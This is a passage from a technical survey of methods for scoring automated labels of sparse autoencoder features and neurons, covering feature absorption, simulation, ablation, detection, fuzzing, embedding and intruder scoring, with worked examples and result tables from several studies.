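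Sometimes the missed cases follow no such rule. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires. They call this feature absorption, and it results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that the directions for "starts with S" and "short" each have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the model's activity on the word "short" is their sum. With one feature for each direction, both must activate, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature's direction is the sum of the two, that feature can reconstruct the activity alone. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the "starts with S" feature does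 not fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. When they occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, more general one, the autoencoder's feature for the general one stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

To test for absorption in a real model, they first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the first letter of a word from the model's internal activity. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the first-letter features. The model had the first-letter information in these cases, so the text was not the reason the features were inactive. Next, they set each active feature's activation to zero to measure how much it contributed to the model's ability to name the first letter. They counted a case as absorption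 if one feature had a much larger effect than any other and its direction was partly aligned with the probe's.

The "short" feature passed this test. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. That would help explain why sensitivity falls with autoencoder size in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, though nobody has shown how much of the decline it explains.

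The test probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several features act together or where the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the first letter's information to a later token. Finally, the test needs labelled examples of the concept. These are easy to produce for first letters, but testing a concept like brain science would require first collecting enough labelled text to train a probe.

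A label that listed the exceptions, such as "words starting with S, except 'short'", would be more accurate, but the list of absorbed words could be long and would look arbitrary. Adding a missing condition such as "after 'on'", by contrast, gives a useful label.

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features, so a feature can also be silent because others are more active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained autoencoders of three sizes on GPT-2, using three values of $k$. For features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, while the averages for the three sizes stayed between 0.570 and 0.589. In the group of features just above the cutoff for being kept, 94.1% of firings were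 lost in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest above it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a feature for a particular word should go silent when a paraphrase replaces that word.

These results conflict with *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, in which larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity and those with more active features had higher sensitivity. The autoencoder's design can't be the only reason, because that study also included TopK autoencoders. The features also differ in rarity. Huang and colleagues call theirs rare, but most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied are rarer, and features that rare are missing from the averages for GPT-2. The cause of a single missed case, at least, is easy to check, because the encoder still computes a score for the inactive feature. A positive score just below the cutoff means that other features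 outranked it.

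## Simulation scoring

Simulation scoring tests how well a label predicts a unit's activations on new text. OpenAI introduced it in its 2023 work on GPT-2. A language model called the simulator, in this case GPT-4, reads the label and a passage and predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a good label has to predict where the unit fires and how strongly.

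### From a label to a score

The instructions tell the simulator that activations run from 0 to 10 and that most are 0. A few worked examples with other neurons come next, followed by the label and the passage, with one token per line. For each token $t$, the simulator gives a probability $p_t(k)$ to every whole number $k$ from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the expected value:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_t(k)$$

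If the simulator gives a 50% chance to 8, 30% to 10 and 20% to 5, the simulated activation is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The score is then the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the true ones $a_t$, over all tokens in all the test passages:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose a feature has the label "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" and the test text is only five tokens long.

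| Token | Simulated | True | Simulated minus average | True minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 16 |
| Golden | 6 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Gate | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Bridge | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| opened | 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 8 |

Both averages are 4. The products add up to 42, and the squared differences add up to 56 and 74, so the score is 42 divided by the square root of 56 × 74, or 0.65. "Golden" lowered the score most, because the simulator predicted a strong response there and the feature barely fired.

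Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so doubling every prediction or adding 3 to each would still give 0.65. This is useful because a label contains no information about the size of a unit's activations. But a researcher who wants to use the predictions in place of real activations has to calibrate them first. The simplest way is to fit a straight line, which in this example multiplies each prediction by 0.75 and adds 1. The calibrated predictions account for $\rho^2$ of the variance in the true activations, here 43%. A score of 0.8 would still leave 36% of the variance on the test tokens unexplained.

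### All at once or token by token

In the all-at-once version, the simulator processes the whole passage in a single request, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes probabilities for what comes next at every position, so the researcher can look up the probability it assigned to each number from 0 to 10 just before each "unknown". The worked examples switch from "unknown" to real numbers partway through so that the simulator treats a number as a possible continuation.

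The token-by-token version sends a separate request for each token, with the text cut off at that point, to get one predicted activation. In both versions, the simulator has access only to the text up to the current token, as GPT-2 does, and not to its own earlier predictions.

The second version uses far more computation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it needs about 497,000 input tokens for 100 passages, compared with about 105,000 for the all-at-once version. However, the all-at-once version needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a simpler variant in which Google's Gemini Flash writes out its predictions as a list of numbers. This works with any model, but researchers can't see how the simulator divided its confidence between high and low values.

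### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of its labels scored poorly, and that most of the neurons whose labels reached 0.8 were "not very interesting". *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons on a test that included the strongest examples. A correlation of that size explains about 2% of the variance. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

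A low score can come from the label, the simulator or the unit. OpenAI found some evidence for each. Human-written labels scored higher than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's improved when it proposed counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. People were also better simulators than the models. The choice of simulator still matters with newer models, since Paulo and colleagues got higher average scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Llama 3.1 70b.

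To study how much the neurons themselves contribute to low scores, OpenAI looked for directions that were easier to label than neurons. The researchers started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its true activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After several rounds, the average score was 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. Because the procedure optimises the score, the result shows that the layer contains directions with simple labels, but not that the model uses them.

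A label might also score well without meaning much to a person. GPT-4 both wrote and read the labels, so it could in principle have used wording that only it would understand as intended. OpenAI checked this by asking people which labels they preferred, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring ones. Paulo and colleagues later had people rate how well the labels of 81 features fit a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation between these ratings and the simulation scores was 0.60, so the two agree in general but often disagree about particular labels.

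### Top-and-random sampling

OpenAI usually scored a label on ten passages, five from among the neuron's strongest examples and five drawn at random from the corpus. This is known as top-and-random sampling. The strongest examples are included partly because a rarely active unit might otherwise be inactive in every passage, which would leave the correlation undefined. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the strongest examples also give an idea of how well the method would work on units with a single meaning, since many neurons have several and no short label could predict all of their activity.

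Labels score much worse on random text alone. According to Oikarinen and Weng, most of OpenAI's labels scored close to zero on random text when the researchers measured the effect on the model's output.

Paulo and colleagues describe top-and-random sampling as a way to reduce variance with little computation, though it introduces some bias. The bias is easy to underestimate. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "Titanic" and 4 on the names of other ships, which are ten times as common, and its label is "the Titanic". A simulator that follows the label predicts 10 on "Titanic" and 0 elsewhere. If the five random passages mention no ships, the score is 1, but the correlation over the whole corpus would be 0.62.

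The random passages also add many tokens for which the correct prediction is obviously zero. Adding 95 such tokens to the five in the Golden Gate Bridge example would raise the score from 0.65 to 0.84, although the predictions for the original five would be no better. A 2023 post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports that many directions had a high correlation across top and random passages together but little or none within a single passage. This may partly explain why the features of an untrained autoencoder in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) had an average score clearly above zero, though well below that of features from trained autoencoders.

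### The label "2000 and 2001"

Labels that are too broad can also get a perfect score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows this with the neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". All five of the strongest passages contain "2000", where the simulator's prediction is right, so only the five random passages can reveal the mistake. If a share $q$ of the corpus mentions "2001", the probability that at least one of them does is

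$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, the label gets a score of 1 in 99.5% of tests, even though it is wrong for half of the cases it covers. The researcher would need 693 random passages to have a 50% chance of finding one with "2001".

A single incorrect prediction in the sample would not lower the score by much. Suppose the ten passages contain 640 tokens, and the simulator correctly predicts an activation of 10 on five occurrences of "2000" but incorrectly predicts 10 on one occurrence of "2001". The correlation is still 0.91. If the two years were equally common in the whole corpus, the correlation there would be 0.71.

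The argument assumes that the strongest passages never mention "2001", which is doubtful for this pair of years. If one in ten of them did, the five strongest passages would expose the error 41% of the time. The assumption is more plausible for EleutherAI's similar example, a unit that fires on "stop" only when it follows "don't". The strongest passages would all contain "don't stop", and most other uses of "stop" would be in different texts. OpenAI found a "don't stop" neuron while developing its method, and noticed that its labels tended to be too broad.

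### Ablation scoring

A correlation treats an error in the same way whether or not it would affect the model. OpenAI therefore proposed a second score, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. The researcher runs each text $x$ through the model three times: once normally, once with the calibrated simulated activations $s$ in place of the neuron's own, and once with the neuron fixed at its average activation $\mu$. Writing $m$, $m_s$ and $m_\mu$ for the model's predictions in the three runs, the score is

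$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_s(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m_\mu(x),\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Here it is averaged over all token positions in the text. If fixing the neuron at its average changes the predictions by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.006, the score is 0.4. A perfect simulation scores 1, a label no more useful than the average scores 0, and a misleading label can score below 0.

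Ablation scoring is closer to what matters for understanding a model, but it still tests a label that describes inputs. A neuron labeled "days of the week" could get a perfect ablation score even if no one knew how the neuron affects the output. Ablation scoring also takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI mostly used correlation instead, having found it a reasonable proxy.

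### Simulation on images

Oikarinen and Weng adapted both scores to image models. Their labels are weighted lists of concepts, so the simulator only has to estimate the probability that each concept $c_i$ is present in an image $x$. The simulated activation is the weighted sum:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

For example, the label of the neuron that responds to snow and skiing begins with weights of 2.78 on "snowmobile", 2.60 on "ski" and 1.97 on "sled". If an image has a 90% chance of containing skis, a 10% chance of containing a snowmobile and none of the other concepts, the simulated activation is about 2.6.

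The probabilities come from SigLIP, a model that judges how well an image matches a phrase. It processes each image only once, whatever the label, so the researchers could test every label on 10,000 random images and did not need top-and-random sampling. These are their averages for neurons near the end of ResNet-50. The first three methods give each neuron a single label, mostly based on its strongest activations.

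| Labelling method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from existing annotations | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and simulator should be different models, because otherwise a misunderstanding they share would go unnoticed. In the last row, both models are versions of SigLIP, which could have inflated the result, but the advantage remained when Oikarinen and Weng used a simulator from another model family.

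The ablation scores are much lower than the correlations. Oikarinen and Weng found a quadratic relationship between the two, and a simple calculation gives a similar result. After calibration, the typical error of a simulated activation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the error from always using the average. Their version of the ablation score measures the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error). If that change is proportional to the size of the activation error, the score should be about $1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This gives 0.07 for a correlation of 0.38 and 0.04 for 0.29, close to the measured values. By the same reasoning, a correlation of 0.8 would give an ablation score of only 0.4. Scores from OpenAI's version should be somewhat higher, at about $\rho^2$, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of a small change.

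The calibration method also affects the scores. OpenAI calculated the scaling constants from the correlation, whereas Oikarinen and Weng searched for the constants that gave the best ablation score on a separate set of images. The search produced noticeably higher scores but took more computation.

### Putting simulated features back into a model

Ablation scoring replaces one unit at a time. If labels captured what a layer represents, it should be possible to replace all its units at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to stand in for the layer's feed-forward part, allowed 32 features to be active on each token, and labelled all the features automatically. They then gave the language model Llama 3 8B each label with a text, and it predicted the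 feature's activation on the text's last token. Testing the whole transcoder on 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions.

The raw predictions were useless because Llama predicted high activations far too often. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalization, which replaces each prediction with the true activation of the same rank. If a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of predictions stay above zero.

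Even with this correction, the results were poor. The transcoder already raised the model's loss to that of an early version of Pythia, trained on 25% of the data, when it used its real activations. Replacing all the activations with simulated ones raised the loss to that of a version trained on 10–15%. Zeroing the feed-forward output had a similar effect, so a simulator that ignored the labels and always predicted zero activation would have done almost as well. Simulating a random selection of features was worse than zeroing them, while simulating those with the best labels did less damage. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, later called the attempt "mostly negative".

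The paper blames false alarms, where the simulator predicts activity in a silent feature. A simulator that correctly recognised silence 99% of the time would still produce about 327 false alarms per token, ten times the number of features that are really active. It would have to be right about silence 99.9% of the time to keep false alarms below true firings. The simulator was right only around 80% of the time, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Quantile normalization removes most of these, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero.

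Ordinary simulation scores can hide this problem. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000, and its label covers every firing but also wrongly applies to 1% of the silent tokens. If the simulator outputs only yes or no, its correlation with the feature's firing is 0.30 over the whole corpus. In ten top-and-random passages with 640 tokens and five firings in total, we would expect only about six false positives, and the correlation is about 0.66.

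The experiment is a severe test, and some of the failure may come from its design. Llama 3 8B is a small model, and a stronger simulator might make better use of the same labels. The calibration also relied on only 10,000 predictions per feature. When Paulo and Belrose used the empirical distribution as the target for the correction, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expected a larger calibration sample to help but lacked the resources to test this. Still, a false-alarm rate of 20% is so far from the required 0.1% that better calibration alone seems unlikely to be enough.

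### Whether predicting strength is worthwhile

Simulation tests whether a label predicts which tokens activate the unit and how strongly, which a yes-or-no question about a passage does not test. A label that correctly predicts strong firing on the Golden Gate Bridge and weak firing on other bridges gets credit for the difference.

Paulo and colleagues expect a yes-or-no prediction of whether a sparse feature fires to capture most of its variance. They also object that simulation has traditionally concentrated on passages where the feature fires, which make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Recognising passages where it does not fire seems more important to them. The experiment on Pythia supports this objection.

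Whether they are right about the variance depends on the shape of the feature's activations. Suppose the nonzero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the feature fires rarely. A perfect yes-or-no predictor, which gives $m$ when the feature fires and zero otherwise, captures a share of the variance of approximately

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The share of variance that a yes-or-no answer can capture doesn't depend on the firing rate, so sparsity alone doesn't make activation strength unimportant. The share is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean and 20% if it is twice the mean. It is about 50% for the feature whose average activation fell from 10 in the strongest decile to 0.3 in the weakest. Features with heavy tails, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as typical, could therefore have a lot of variance that a yes-or-no answer can't capture.

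A simulator can use that variance only if the label helps it predict activation strength, and most labels are short phrases that don't indicate which cases are strong. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores correlated most closely with fuzzing scores, which ignore how strongly the tokens activate the feature.

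## Detection and fuzzing

A simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed an easier task that treats the label as a classifier. Someone who reads the label should be able to separate the passages that activate the feature from those that don't. They built four scores on this idea. In detection and fuzzing, a language model answers yes or no. Surprisal scoring uses probabilities and embedding scoring uses similarities, so neither requires a model to answer a question.

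### One feature, two tests

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages in random order, and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether every marked token fits the label. Real items mark the tokens where the feature fires, and false items mark other tokens. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test.

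One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9b scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its label was about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", in text that is often formal or descriptive. Paulo and colleagues give these examples of how the scorer handled it:

| Test | Passage | Marked tokens | Feature fires | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | "This is needed because Magento" | is needed | yes | yes |
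| Fuzzing | "this is technically correct syntax" | is | yes | yes |
| Detection | "This is needed because Magento" | none | yes | no |
| Detection | "this is technically correct syntax" | none | yes | no |
| Detection | preventing larger issues "is better in the long run" | none | no | yes |
| Detection | a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force" | none | no | yes |

Fuzzing was easier mostly because the tokens were marked. The scorer only had to recognize that "is" links a subject to something and that a random token, such as "because", usually doesn't. In detection there were no marks, and nearly every passage of English prose contains a linking verb, so the label did little to help the scorer pick out the passages that activated the feature. The label describes the right kind of token but omits the context, which in these examples is that "is" follows "this". A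 label that mentioned "this" would probably have scored well on both tests.

The opposite fault is a label that describes the right passages but the wrong tokens. Suppose a feature fires on the quantities in recipes and its label is just "recipes". Detection would give this label a nearly perfect score, because the scorer doesn't have to identify which tokens activate the feature. Fuzzing might expose the fault, depending on where the researcher puts the false marks.

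Two fuzzing scores are comparable only if the researchers made the false items in the same way. EleutherAI's 2024 blog post made them from passages that activate the feature. It took seven passages from each decile and marked the correct tokens in five. In the other two, it marked random tokens on which the feature was inactive. If the label were "recipes", a scorer who accepted every item from a recipe would be right on all the real items and wrong on all the false ones, for a balanced score of 0.50. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels, has a version called *eleuther_fuzz* that makes false items by marking random tokens in passages that don't activate the feature. The same scorer would reject all of these because they are about something else, and the label would score 1.00. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)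 uses both kinds of false item equally, which would give 0.75.

Placing false marks in activating passages makes the test stricter, but EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70b, was very bad at recognising them. EleutherAI suggested that the task might be too hard for the model, and found this worrying because the false marks were on random tokens. Marks can also give a scorer cues unrelated to the label, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines.

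### Surprisal and embedding scoring

Surprisal scoring uses the fact that a good description of a text makes the text easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of a passage $x$ after reading the label $z$, and again after reading a fixed stand-in, $\tilde z$, which is "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the label's information value for that passage:

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

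Suppose the label is about banking. For a passage about a bank's directors, the log-probability is −90 with the label and −97 with the stand-in, so $V$ is 7. For a passage about gardening, the two values are −85 and −84, so $V$ is −1. The score is the AUC, the chance that a random activating passage has a higher $V$ than a random silent one. Subtracting the stand-in's value is necessary because some passages are easier to predict whatever the label is. Here the gardening passage is more probable than the banking passage even with the banking label.

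Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters converts the label and each passage into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, that represent their meaning. The similarity between them is the cosine of the angle between the lists,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and the score is again an AUC, with the passages ranked by similarity to the label. Paulo and colleagues found that a model with seven billion parameters did not do significantly better.

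This method works poorly for labels about grammar. One feature fires on the word "plus", and its label is about logical operators and conjunctions. A sentence about potato bread that begins with "Plus" is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions, and the label scored 0.43. In simulation, where the scorer could apply the label word by word, the same label scored 0.73.

### Costs and agreement

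Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to test the labels of 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70b | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50. In detection, about 70% of the text the scorer reads is the same instructions repeated for each group of five passages, so a provider that charges less for repeated text would lower the price further.

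The table may understate the savings. Detection and fuzzing scores were similar with Llama and Claude, but simulation scores were higher with Claude, so Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing detection with Llama to simulation with Claude. Outside users don't have access to the Claude probabilities that the all-at-once method needs, so they would have to simulate token by token, at about 370 times the cost of detection with Llama. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore use detection to test each label on far more passages, including weakly activating ones.

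The cheaper scores are not interchangeable with simulation or with one another. These are the rank correlations across 800 labels for features in four layers of Gemma 2 9b:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores depend on whether a label identifies the right tokens, while embedding and surprisal scores depend mostly on whether it fits the passage as a whole. Detection agrees fairly well with fuzzing, embedding and surprisal. Some of this agreement probably comes from the features themselves, since a feature that fires only on one rare word is easy to label well by any measure. The agreement between detection and fuzzing may also depend on the set-up, since EleutherAI's earlier work on GPT-2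 found no correlation between them for labels written from randomly sampled examples.

Fuzzing and simulation can give the same label very different scores. One label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, which is easy. The simulator had to predict which parts of a link activate the feature, and the label doesn't specify them. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. Fuzzing and detection together take little compute and test the label on both tokens and passages.

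### Which silent passages to use

Researchers usually draw the non-activating passages at random, so a detection test rarely gives a label a lower score for being too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 60 of its 100 activating passages contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop", and the scorer applies every label perfectly.

| Label | Score with random silent passages | Score with silent passages that contain "stop" |
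|---|---|---|
| "stop" | about 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the negatives are random passages, the overly broad label scores as well as the correct one and better than the overly narrow one. A researcher who wrote several labels for each feature and kept the highest-scoring one would therefore tend to keep broad labels. The broad label does no better than guessing on hard negatives, which in this example are passages that contain "stop" in other contexts.

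Many published scores come from the easiest version of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for instance, measures detection by comparing a feature's strongest passages with random ones, so a label can still score well if it is too broad or misses weak activations. Even so, features in the small model Pythia-160M averaged only 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the corpus.

One way to find hard negatives, which EleutherAI tried, is to use passages that activate features whose decoder directions are close to the target feature's. A large autoencoder often splits one concept among several similar features, and a precise label should distinguish between them. But a passage can activate both the similar feature and the target, in which case it isn't a negative and a scorer is right to accept it. EleutherAI put its results in an appendix because it had not fully accounted for such cases.

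*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this error by requiring the target feature to be silent. It tested 100 random features from each of eight language models. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the labels, and another, Mistral Small, gave its confidence that each passage activated the feature. These are the AUCs for ordinary autoencoders:

| Model under study | Random silent passages | Passages that activate a similar feature |
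|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight | 0.792 | 0.677 |

On average, the harder passages removed about 40% of the labels' advantage over guessing. They also changed the order of the models. GPT-2's features ranked seventh of eight with random passages and third with the harder ones. This test may have been easier for GPT-2 because its autoencoder has about 3,000 features, compared with about 14,000 for Gemma-2-9B. With fewer features, the one most similar to the labeled feature may be less similar to it, so GPT-2's higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that its labels are more precise.

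The choice of passages can also reverse a conclusion about autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* mainly proposes removing the direction of greatest variance in a model's activations before training the autoencoder. When Mistral wrote the labels and Qwen scored them, this raised the average score of the 100 most important GPT-2 features from 0.665 to 0.715 with random passages, but lowered it slightly, from 0.629 to 0.619, with the harder passages. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the change in score was +0.113 with random passages and −0.004 with the harder ones. When Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, however, scores for both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B still improved with the harder passages, so the result also depends on which models write and score the labels.

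A low score on passages from similar features does not always mean the label is wrong. Searching for similar directions would tend to find cases of feature absorption, such as the "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short". The scorer would reasonably judge that a passage containing "short" fits the label "words starting with S", and the test would count this as an error. The scorer may also fail to apply a subtle but correct label. Before rewriting a label, a researcher should read some of the passages counted as errors.

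Ma and colleagues (2025) select sentences that do not activate the feature but are similar to ones that do. Their method can therefore find errors that a search through the autoencoder's other features would miss, such as those in contexts where no similar feature fires. They say that existing labels tend to be too broad, which is consistent with the drop in scores for the eight models.

Both approaches are limited to passages that exist in the corpus. Rewriting a passage gives the researcher more control, because they can change one thing and keep the rest. EleutherAI suggested replacing the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, or keeping the token and replacing the words around it. If a feature labelled "small amounts" fires on "tiny" but not on "minute" in the same sentence, the label is too broad. If a feature still fires when the rest of the sentence is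 about something else, a label that mentions the original topic is probably too narrow.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote text to test features that seemed to represent reasoning. When they inserted a few of the tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, 45% to 90% of the candidate features fired. They also had a language model write two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. A feature that fires because of a few inserted words may be detecting the vocabulary of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "wait", instead of the reasoning itself. Testing on random passages would seldom reveal this, because text that uses such words heavily usually contains reasoning.

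A label can pass all of these tests and still fail to identify its feature, because other features have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". The experts' notes on some of these features mention restrictions that the label omits, such as algebra or scientific and coding contexts.

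McCann proposes discrimination scoring to penalise such labels. For a feature $f$, the researcher finds the $k$ features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each such feature $g$, they draw pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. If $J(t)$ is the scorer's confidence that a text fits the label of $f$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

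If $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in code, the label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so the score would be about 0.5. Adding "in algebra" to the label would raise the score. McCann estimates that with eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score, but has not yet run it.

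The count of 101 probably overstates the problem. Those features come from two language models and 18 layers, and two features in different layers may both respond to all plural nouns. "Plural nouns" would then be a correct label for each, and the researcher would have to distinguish them by their layer or their effect on the output. McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing each label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would penalise correct labels too, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

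### Scoring without a label

A low detection score may mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer failed to describe it. To separate these cases, Paulo and Belrose removed the label from the test. In their method, intruder detection, the evaluator sees five passages. Four activate the feature at about the same strength, and the tokens where it fires are marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and random tokens in it are marked. The evaluator has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

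Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from the small model SmolLM2-135M and found the intruder 64% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They were more accurate on strong activations than on weak ones, but still well above chance on the weakest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores agreed closely with theirs, so a model can do most of the scoring.

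They also tried a cheaper version that uses an embedding model. It takes a new activating passage $q$ and compares its average similarity to the activating examples $E^+$ with its average similarity to silent ones $E^-$:

$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the passage resembles the other activating passages more than the non-activating ones. The calculation is reversed for a non-activating passage, and the two together give an AUC. An ordinary embedding model did poorly, perhaps because it didn't process the marks correctly, so Paulo and Belrose trained it further on about 300 features from another model. This raised the method's correlation with fuzzing from 0.50 to 0.87, while its correlation with detection fell from 0.60 to 0.52. They had chosen the training features for their high fuzzing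 and detection scores, which may partly explain the agreement with fuzzing.

Another variation tests whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different activation decile, and the evaluator must identify it. If a feature simply indicated whether a single concept was present, its strong and weak examples would look alike, and the evaluator could only guess, with a 20% chance of being right. Llama 3.1 70b was right 51% of the time when one passage came from the weakest decile and four from the strongest, so many features don't fit that description. With one strong passage and four weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because weak examples are so varied that a typical strong example looks less out of place than some of them.

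Comparing intruder detection with ordinary detection helps show whether the label or the feature is at fault. The feature that fires on "this is" scored 0.43 on detection, but an evaluator who saw four passages with "is" marked would probably easily find a fifth with random marks. That would suggest keeping the feature and rewriting its label. If both scores are low, the feature may have no clear pattern for a better explainer to describe, or the pattern may depend on text outside the 32 tokens the evaluator sees.

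A high intruder score shows that the activating passages have something recognisable in common, but not that anyone can say what it is. Paulo and Belrose accept this, because they don't think a feature needs a short verbal description to be interpretable. But a pattern that nobody can describe is of limited use to a researcher who wants to search a million features for one about deception. The intruder is also usually an easy negative. If four activating passages have "stop" marked, an evaluator could pick out the intruder without noticing that "don't" or "won't" comes before each "stop", and would then wrongly expect the feature to fire on "bus stop".

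## Blinded human rating

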